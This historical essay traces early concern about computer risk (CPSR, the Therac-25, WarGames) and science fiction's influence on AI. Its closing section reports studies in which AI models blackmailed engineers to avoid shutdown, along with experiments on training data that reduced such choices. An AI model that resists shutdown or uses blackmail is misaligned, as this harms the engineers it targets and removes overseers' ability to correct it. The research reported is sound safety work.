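While AI researchers worried about their funding, some of their colleagues were trying to prevent a nuclear war. In 1981 Severo Ornstein, who had once worked on the American air defence system, helped start a mailing list at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto for people who feared that computers might help cause such a war. The group named itself Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) the next year. Finn and DuPont (2020), in *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism*, reconstructed its first decade from archives and interviews. CPSR modelled its local chapters on those of a similar organisation of doctors, and at its peak, in 1988 and 1989, it had 21 chapters and 3,100 paying members. Its first president was Brian Cantwell Smith, who wrote *The Limits of Correctness*.

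AI researchers and their critics had real incidents to discuss. Borning (1987), in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, describes one that began at 1:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, when screens at the headquarters of the American bomber force showed two missiles on their way from Soviet submarines, and then more. The crews of about 100 bombers started their engines, and a command aircraft took off in Hawaii. After three minutes and twelve seconds, the officers in charge cancelled the alert because screens at different command posts showed different attacks and those at the warning centre showed none.

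The cause was a single faulty chip. The warning centre constantly tested the lines by sending messages in the same form as a real warning, with a zero for the number of missiles. When the chip failed, it began replacing the zero with random digits, and the system had none of the standard checks that would have caught this. The engineers left everything as it was, hoping to see the error again, and it recurred three days later.

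Borning, a computer scientist at the University of Washington who did this work with CPSR, did not think that the United States had come close to war, because people had had time to notice that something was wrong. He feared that launch-on-warning, the policy of firing missiles before the enemy's have landed, would take away most of that time. The physicist Richard Garwin, one of the policy's advocates, had calculated the risk that a stray signal would happen to match the secret launch code. He found that even with a thousand stray signals a minute, the risk would shorten the average human life by less than a tenth of a second. Borning accepted the calculation but called it very misleading because it left out everything else that might go wrong. For example, Garwin proposed launching about fifty missiles unarmed and arming them in flight, but the Soviet Union might see them coming and fire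 back.

Like Smith, Borning argued that nobody could test such a system under the conditions that mattered, and CPSR said the same about President Reagan's missile shield, the Strategic Defense Initiative. CPSR found an ally in David Parnas, a software engineer who resigned from the project's advisory panel in 1985 because he was convinced that the software could never be trustworthy. Jon Jacky made the case to a wider public that year in *The Atlantic*. He writes in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons* that he believes this was the first popular article about the shield's software problem. Geoffrey Hinton, who worked on neural networks, left Carnegie Mellon for Toronto partly because he objected to American computer scientists taking part in the project. Decades later he became one of the best-known people to warn about AI.

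### Artificial intelligence in weapons

CPSR's campaign did cover AI. DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) announced a new generation of "machine intelligence technology" for defence. The military had paid for most American AI research since the late 1950s but, according to *Computing, research, and war*, had not tied it to specific products until the 1980s. The plan named three: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help manage battles for an aircraft carrier group.

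Ornstein, Smith and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman criticised the plan in 1984 in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and *Computers and People* also carried their assessment in 1985. They argued that AI systems, like all computer systems, may act inappropriately in unanticipated situations and should therefore not make decisions that could have devastating results. In *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise*, other computer professionals gave a similar opinion of expert systems in nuclear weapons. Terry Winograd, who had given up AI research, worried that expert systems would cut experts off from the unforeseen consequences of their decisions, as Time reported in *Putting Knowledge to Work*.

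One major computing conference refused CPSR a booth, and Finn and DuPont report that some members' activism lost them opportunities because of the military's influence over research funding. So fear of losing funding did not silence everyone, but many of the founders worked at Xerox, where they could avoid military money and their managers left them alone.

The 1984 argument applies to a superintelligence at least as well as to a battle management system, since a more capable machine will meet more situations its makers didn't anticipate. But CPSR's members were mostly saying that computers were much less capable than the Pentagon believed. Someone who had spent the decade explaining that AI wasn't capable enough to be trusted with missiles was unlikely to spend the next one warning that it might become too capable. The two warnings are compatible, but an audience has to believe very different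 things about the same machines to accept each one.

### An overdose every 256th time

Other engineers worked on software that had already killed people. The Therac-25, a Canadian machine for treating cancer with radiation, gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, and at least three died of their injuries. Earlier models had mechanical locks that kept the beam off when the settings were wrong, but the Therac-25 relied mostly on software for this.

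In 1993, Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner published a reconstruction of the accidents. At a hospital in Texas, an operator selected X-rays by mistake and changed this to electrons within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets. The screen showed the correction, but another part of the program had not registered it. In Washington state, the fault was in a counter. The program added one to the counter on each pass through its set-up routine, and checked the position of the equipment whenever the counter was not zero. The counter could only go up to 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. If the operator pressed a certain button at that moment, the beam came on at full strength with nothing in place to spread it out.

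Leveson had already been working out how to prevent such accidents. An engineer first lists the ways a system could hurt someone, then works backwards from each to the combinations of events that would cause it, and changes the design so that those combinations can't occur. Anything that can't be checked this way should stay out of the most dangerous systems. The Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* applies a similar rule to the control of nuclear weapons and excludes AI altogether.

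This became an engineering discipline with methods that students could learn. Research on AI risk might have developed within it, but its methods suit a machine whose possible actions an engineer can list in advance. They are much harder to apply to a machine that finds its own ways of reaching a goal, and few people were building such machines for hospitals.

### What AI risk lacked

Computer scientists organised against missile defence at a time when the government was paying for the system, critics could describe how it would fail, and Congress had yet to decide how much to spend. Similarly, with the Therac-25, hospitals had bought the machines, investigators could find the errors in the program, and regulators had to decide whether to let doctors keep using them.

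Governments paid for AI research too, but hardly anyone was paying for a superhuman machine. Cyc probably came closest, since Lenat expected it to teach itself and invent new methods. No one seems to have campaigned against it, and most of its critics doubted that it would work.

People concerned about AI risk also had no failure that an engineer could examine. Wiener, Good and Minsky had explained clearly enough how a machine might pursue the wrong goal, but they could not point to a faulty chip or counter, or to a near miss like the one in June 1980. Weld and Etzioni came much closer in 1994 with their disk-clearing program. A few researchers responded to them, which suggests that a precise description can start some research even when nobody is about to build anything dangerous.

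The clearest thing AI risk lacked was a decision that anyone could influence. In 1985 a researcher could turn down money for missile defence, and a voter could write to a senator about it, but nobody was about to approve or forbid a superintelligence. De Garis called for a world conference on the subject in 1989, but such a conference would have had nothing to vote on.

The later history of CPSR suggests that such decisions matter a lot. After the Cold War eased, it lost about a third of its members in two years, although most of the missiles remained. It had lost its foundation funding as well as its main cause. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a new group that campaigned for freedom on the internet, gave CPSR $275,000 for work on civil liberties, and CPSR shifted toward that work. This was a sensible choice, since the police and the courts were making decisions about the internet every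 month.

This comparison looks for what the dangers that attracted attention had in common, but other dangers may have met the same conditions and attracted none. The debate about jobs also fits only in part, because the fear was partly of machines that did not exist. In the early 1960s many Americans feared that "cybernation", a mixture of computers and automation, would put them out of work. President Kennedy called unemployment caused by technology the main domestic challenge of the decade, and a government bibliography listed more than 800 publications on the effects of automation from 1956 to 1963. Factories were already automating, but Garvey thinks that AI researchers' promises contributed directly to the alarm, and that it faded in the late 1960s as people saw that the promised machines were not coming.

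In the mid-1960s, ARPA was funding AI research generously, and Simon and Minsky were publicly predicting machines as capable as people. The deadlines for those predictions had not yet passed, so broken promises cannot explain why people were quiet about AI risk at the time. Good published his paper on the ultraintelligent machine in 1965. The year before, President Johnson had set up a national commission to study how automation affected jobs.

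## Did science fiction help or hinder serious attention?

Engineers had no concrete defect to examine in the case of AI risk, but many novels and films had depicted it. People disagree about whether this fiction helped the subject get serious attention. Some think fictional machines made the danger familiar to millions and drew a few of them into the subject. Others think the stories made it look childish, so serious researchers stayed away. There is evidence for both views, but much of it is testimony from after 2000.

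### The Frankenstein complex

Isaac Asimov called the fear of robots the "Frankenstein complex", after the scientist in Mary Shelley's novel whose creature turns on him. Aberystwyth University quotes his definition of it as "the unreasoning human fear of robots". His stories treat this fear as a neurosis. According to Robohub's *The original I, Robot had a Frankenstein complex*, his characters say the Three Laws gave people enough confidence in robots to get over it.

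Asimov partly blamed bad fiction, complaining in 1964 that the pulp magazines had only one robot plot, in which people create robots and the robots destroy them. He presented himself as the writer who changed this. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Frankenstein Monster* calls this claim a little disingenuous, because Eando Binder had published a story about a sympathetic robot in January 1939.

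He also argued that makers of robots would give them safety features, because people think about danger whenever they make something. Knives have hilts, stairs have banisters and pressure cookers have safety valves, and he saw a robot as simply another artifact.

The pressure cooker comparison supports safety research at least as well as it supports staying calm. Pressure cookers have valves because engineers worked out how they explode. In 1964 nobody had done the same for a machine that chooses its own methods, except in Asimov's fiction. Calling the fear a complex also shifts attention from the machine to the person worried about it. That person's fear may be irrational, but engineers still have to check whether the machine is dangerous.

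Asimov seems to have known this when he introduced the term in "Little Lost Robot" (1947), the story of the falling weight. Officials have weakened the First Law, and the robot psychologist Susan Calvin wants to destroy all the robots that might be affected. A colleague tells her that her Frankenstein complex has "a certain justification" (quoted in Wiktionary's *Frankenstein complex*), but he thinks she is overreacting. At the end of the story, one of the robots attacks her.

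### "Science fiction" as a dismissal

There is little direct evidence that AI researchers before 2000 rejected the danger because it sounded like fiction. McCarthy dismissed the power-hungry robots of science fiction in 1972, but he gave reasons, and Waldrop's "Frankenstein Anxiety" of 1984 was about jobs.

In the 2000s Lee McCauley, a robotics researcher who had read Asimov at school, e-mailed other researchers to ask whether anyone could build the Three Laws into real robots. He mentioned the public's fear of intelligent robots, which he said the media and Hollywood encouraged. *The 3 Laws of Robotics*, from the University of Memphis, prints five replies. Maja Mataric, of the University of Southern California, wrote that all roboticists knew the laws but that the field did not take them seriously enough to put them in a textbook. Aaron Sloman, of Birmingham, called them "pretty silly".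 He expected intelligent machines to behave better than people do, and thought that most threats from robots would be tiny for the foreseeable future, partly because progress in AI was so hard.

None of the five said that the fear was a neurosis, and Mataric said that safety was a priority for any robot that deals with people. They were mainly rejecting Asimov's solution. Doug Blank, of Bryn Mawr College, pointed out that most robots could not recognise a person as a person, and James Kuffner, of Carnegie Mellon, asked how he was supposed to encode "harm" in a computer. Weld and Etzioni had posed that question as a research problem in 1994, but in these e-mails it was a reason why the laws wouldn't work. A famous fictional answer may have made the question seem less serious, though five e-mails are too few to show how common this was.

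David Krueger had spent ten years in AI research when he wrote *Facing AI extinction*, a 2023 article for *New Scientist*. He writes that after several rounds of hype, most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded. When people outside the field raised the worry again, researchers were too quick to call them ignorant and their worries science fiction, though in his experience the researchers often didn't know the arguments themselves. Before 2012, Krueger knew the arguments but wrongly assumed that experts had good reasons for not being worried.

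This insider's account describes how researchers in a field can stay calm without anyone checking whether they should. But it covers the years around and after 2012, when there were organised outsiders to dismiss, and in 1985 there were hardly any.

AI researchers had also encouraged the comparison with fiction when it suited them. In Communications of the ACM, Haigh writes that their promises drew on older myths and stories about thinking machines. He calls HAL, from *2001*, one of many fictional depictions of those promises, and notes that the filmmakers hired Minsky to get the details right. After the promises failed, a researcher who talked about a machine like HAL might have seemed to be overselling AI again. This makes it hard to separate any damage fiction did from the damage the broken promises did.

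### A president watches *WarGames*

The best evidence that fiction could help comes from *WarGames*, a film that opened in June 1983. In it, the American military discovers that many of its officers would not launch nuclear missiles when ordered to, so it gives the job to a computer that constantly plays war games. David, a teenager looking for new video games, breaks into the computer and starts a game called Global Thermonuclear War.

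The computer does not distinguish between the game and a real war. It keeps playing after David hangs up, and tries to work out the real launch codes so that it can win. The officers can't risk switching it off, because the missile silos would treat the shutdown as a sign that headquarters had been destroyed and would launch automatically. David gets the computer to play noughts and crosses against itself until it learns that some games have no winner. It then simulates every nuclear war it can, finds no winner in any of them, and stops.

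Much of the film's plot matches Wiener's 1960 warning about machines that train on war games, and its officers have the same trouble switching the machine off as the characters in *Colossus*. Far more people saw the film than read Wiener's article.

President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David on 4 June, according to The War Zone's *The Movie War Games Inspired President Reagan To Take Cybersecurity Seriously*. Four days later he met cabinet members and congressmen at the White House. MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity Policies* describes how he put down his notes and asked whether anyone had seen the film. Nobody had, so he told them the plot in detail.

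According to the journalist Kaplan (2016), Reagan then asked General John Vessey, the country's most senior military officer, whether such a thing was possible. Vessey told him a week later that the problem was much worse than he thought. A series of memos and studies followed, and fifteen months after asking his question, Reagan signed NSDD-145, a classified directive that set a national policy on the security of telecommunications and computer systems.

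*WarGames*, a film about a machine with the wrong goal, changed government policy within a year and a half, but the resulting directive was about hacking. Vessey had looked into whether someone could break into the military's most sensitive computers. In Kaplan's account, nobody asks whether the military should let a computer launch missiles, or how anyone would know what such a computer was trying to do. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* counts AI and autonomous weapons among the subjects the film raises, but the directive did not address them.

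Hacking was much easier to act on. The government already owned the computers, and the Milwaukee teenagers whom Moor later wrote about were breaking into such systems at about that time. Experts were also available, including Willis Ware, a RAND computer scientist who had warned about break-ins since 1967 and whom the film's writers had consulted. If Reagan had asked about the computer's goals instead, Vessey would have found a few essays and no research programme. Nobody had started the association Good proposed, which might have been able to help him.

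### Readers who went into AI

Fiction did draw some people to AI risk, including Yudkowsky and Finney, who had both read Vinge's stories. But both worked on the subject outside universities, and Vinge was unusual among novelists in also making the argument in nonfiction.

Researchers have studied science fiction's effect on academic AI more systematically. For *What AI researchers read*, Sarah Dillon and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard interviewed twenty AI researchers in the United Kingdom about their leisure reading. They found that literature played a part in what people researched, why they chose the career, how they formed a community, how they explained their work, how they thought about ethics, and how they imagined the social effects of AI.

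Some examples of science fiction's influence on researchers are small. One team read *Neuromancer* when it came out and wanted a cooler interface. A major research centre named two of its common areas after Asimov and Iain M. Banks, and one researcher took this as a sign that she ought to read them. Another interviewee had wanted to become an expert in cognitive robotics, like Asimov's character Susan Calvin, largely because of his stories.

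The interviews are good evidence that novels brought people into AI, but most of those people went on to build it. A novel that inspires ten people to make robots and one to worry about them could widen the gap between work on building AI and work on its risks. The interviews also could not include anyone whom fiction had discouraged from entering the field.

The interviews also partly support the other view. *Tell me what you read (or watch) and I will tell you* (Dillon, 2022) reports that many of the researchers said they had to contend with stories such as *Frankenstein* and *The Terminator* when they talked to the public. Sometimes they used a story as an example, and sometimes they began by explaining why it was nothing like their work. A researcher who often has to say that AI is not like *The Terminator* may start to dismiss better arguments about AI risk in the same way.

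Dillon warns that claims of direct influence often prove doubtful. Arthur C. Clarke, for example, proposed the communications satellite in a letter to a magazine in 1945, though people say he invented it in a story. Clarke's fictional space elevator did inspire Minsky to spend six months trying to help design one, without success.

### Robots in journals and newspapers

If science fiction had strongly shaped how computer scientists thought about danger, it might show in what they published. For *Reflecting on the presence of science fiction robots in computing literature* (2019), Mubin, Wadibhasme and colleagues searched the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery, one of the field's main publishers, for the names of 18 well-known fictional robots. They found 121 relevant mentions in 102 publications between 1973 and 2017, or a little over two publications a year. Philosophical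 papers mentioned the robots more often than technical ones did. Most of the mentions were neutral or utopian, and they made little use of the robots' darker side.

Not many papers in the computing literature, therefore, expressed worry about killer robots or mocked that worry by naming them. The search would have missed a paper that discussed Asimov's Laws without naming one of the 18 robots, and it doesn't show what researchers said to each other at conferences.

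Newspapers give a better idea of what the public was reading. Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, collected more than three million *New York Times* articles from 1986 to 2016 and picked out over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Three paid readers rated how optimistic each paragraph was and marked which hopes and fears from a list it expressed, including the fear of losing control of AI.

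The fear of losing control of AI was rare. The readers found 231 mentions of it in thirty years, in under 3% of the paragraphs. The count may be slightly too high, because Fast and Horvitz included a paragraph if even one reader marked it. When they checked this rule on a different fear, about military uses, roughly one paragraph in five did not express it. Loss of control was rarest early in the period. In the 1980s, the share of AI articles that mentioned it was less than a third of what it had become by the 2010s. Throughout the thirty years, optimistic articles about AI outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one.

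The timing of news coverage is evidence against the idea that films made the public take the danger of AI seriously. *The Terminator* came out in 1984 and its sequel in 1991, but newspaper interest in losing control of AI grew mostly much later. Coverage of AI as a whole began to rise sharply in late 2009, after neural networks had improved and after a front-page story about a meeting of AI researchers at Asilomar, California, on the long-term future of their field. A *Times* article from that year describes computer scientists debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control. Films may have had little effect on coverage because reporters needed worried scientists to write about.

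The figures also give some support to the view that science fiction hindered serious attention. The association between AI and science fiction in the *Times* was strongest in the early 1990s, when coverage of AI was falling towards its lowest point, in 1995. Readers were therefore seeing less about AI, and a larger share of what they saw was linked to fiction. That might have made the danger easier to dismiss, although the keywords could also have come from ordinary reviews of books and films.

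### Does fiction still distort the debate?

In *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025), the artist and scholar Dejan Grba argues that science fiction does continuing harm. He accepts that it has inspired generations of engineers and can supply metaphors for thought experiments, but denies that it can supply valid forecasts, because its writers are making drama for a popular audience. He also thinks it makes certain ideas seem established whether or not they are sound. According to Grba, speculation about superintelligence has inherited these faults and draws attention away from the harm that AI companies are already doing.

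The novelist Lois McMaster Bujold agrees with part of this. She told the magazine Nautilus that fiction rewards "maximizing drama, not sensible, prudent problem solving". Stories can also advertise the thing they warn about. World Literature Today gives the example of the metaverse, a virtual world that Neal Stephenson invented for the grim future of *Snow Crash* (1992) and that Mark Zuckerberg has since spent billions of dollars trying to build.

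Grba is right that a plot is not evidence, but Wiener, Good, and Weld and Etzioni gave arguments that a reader can check without believing any story. Grba also objects to Bostrom's argument, saying that software with a fixed goal would have no reason to adopt domination as its ultimate purpose. Bostrom's argument doesn't require that, and Minsky's story about a chess-playing robot named Robin makes the argument clearer than Grba's summary does.

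Dillon replies more generally that literature is a way of knowing about the world, and that a detailed story lets people explore a possible future before it arrives. That seems right for questions such as how people would live alongside much cleverer machines, which no experiment could have answered in 1990, but it is less convincing for questions about how likely a disaster is.

In *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices*, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, granted that most films about AI are unrealistic. But he argued that machines much more intelligent than people would probably arrive within the lifetimes of children already born, and would threaten society. He worried more about whom the machines would serve than about losing control of them. Someone can therefore reject the films and still think the subject urgent.

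### Stories as training data

Fiction may now affect AI systems as well as the people who study them. The language models behind today's chatbots first learn to predict enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet, including decades of stories about murderous computers. Such stories could hardly have affected AI systems this way in the 1980s, when programmers wrote the rules of most systems by hand.

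In 2025 the AI company Anthropic published tests in which models from several developers, placed in invented situations, blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Its own Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) reported that the company blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". According to Anthropic researchers quoted in *Better Bedtime Stories for AI* (Finn, 2026), when Claude met a situation that its later training had not covered, it took the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as it expected an AI in such a story to behave.

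Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* describes some of the evidence. The company had suspected that its later training, meant to make a model helpful and safe, was accidentally rewarding bad behaviour. But when it ran a smaller version of that training, the bad behaviour fell slightly and then levelled off. This suggested that the behaviour came from the text the model was first trained on and that the later training had failed to remove it. The company then trained a model on stories about AIs that behave well and documents about the principles it wants Claude to follow. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were unrelated to the test.

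This shows that stories and documents together can improve a model. It doesn't show that hostile stories caused the problem, because nobody removed those stories from the training data. Anthropic also reduced the rate of bad behaviour in a similar set of tests from 22% to about 3% by training on examples in which the model gives thoughtful advice to people facing ethical dilemmas. Because several kinds of good example work, the success of any one of them is weak evidence of what caused the problem.

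Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, came closer to testing the cause. They trained four fairly small language models from scratch, varying only the text about AI in the training data. They trained one on ordinary internet text and another on text with most discussion of AI filtered out, including passages about evil fictional machines such as HAL. For the other two, they added millions of artificial documents to ordinary text, about 1% of the total, showing AIs behaving badly for one model and well for the other. They then gave each model thousands of situations with two possible actions, one of them harmful but tempting, such as avoiding shutdown.

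| What the model read | Harmful choices in situations like those in the added documents | Harmful choices in other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Text about AI clearly affected these models, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect is due to fiction. The filter removed news and research as well as novels, and the added documents included textbook chapters and lectures as well as science fiction and film plots. Tice and colleagues point out that technical papers on AI safety also describe machines that scheme and deceive, so a careful warning might affect a model the same way as a story about Skynet.

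The extra bad examples made no difference in situations that the added documents did not cover. After all four models had gone through the same further training, the one that had read more about badly behaved AIs made fewer harmful choices than the one that had read ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing a lot of bad behaviour early in training may make it easier for later training to target. The model that had read about well-behaved AIs still did best. When the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, it made harmful choices 9% of the time, against 34% for the model that had read ordinary text. On these results, a developer would gain more by adding stories about well-behaved AIs than by removing stories like *The Terminator*.
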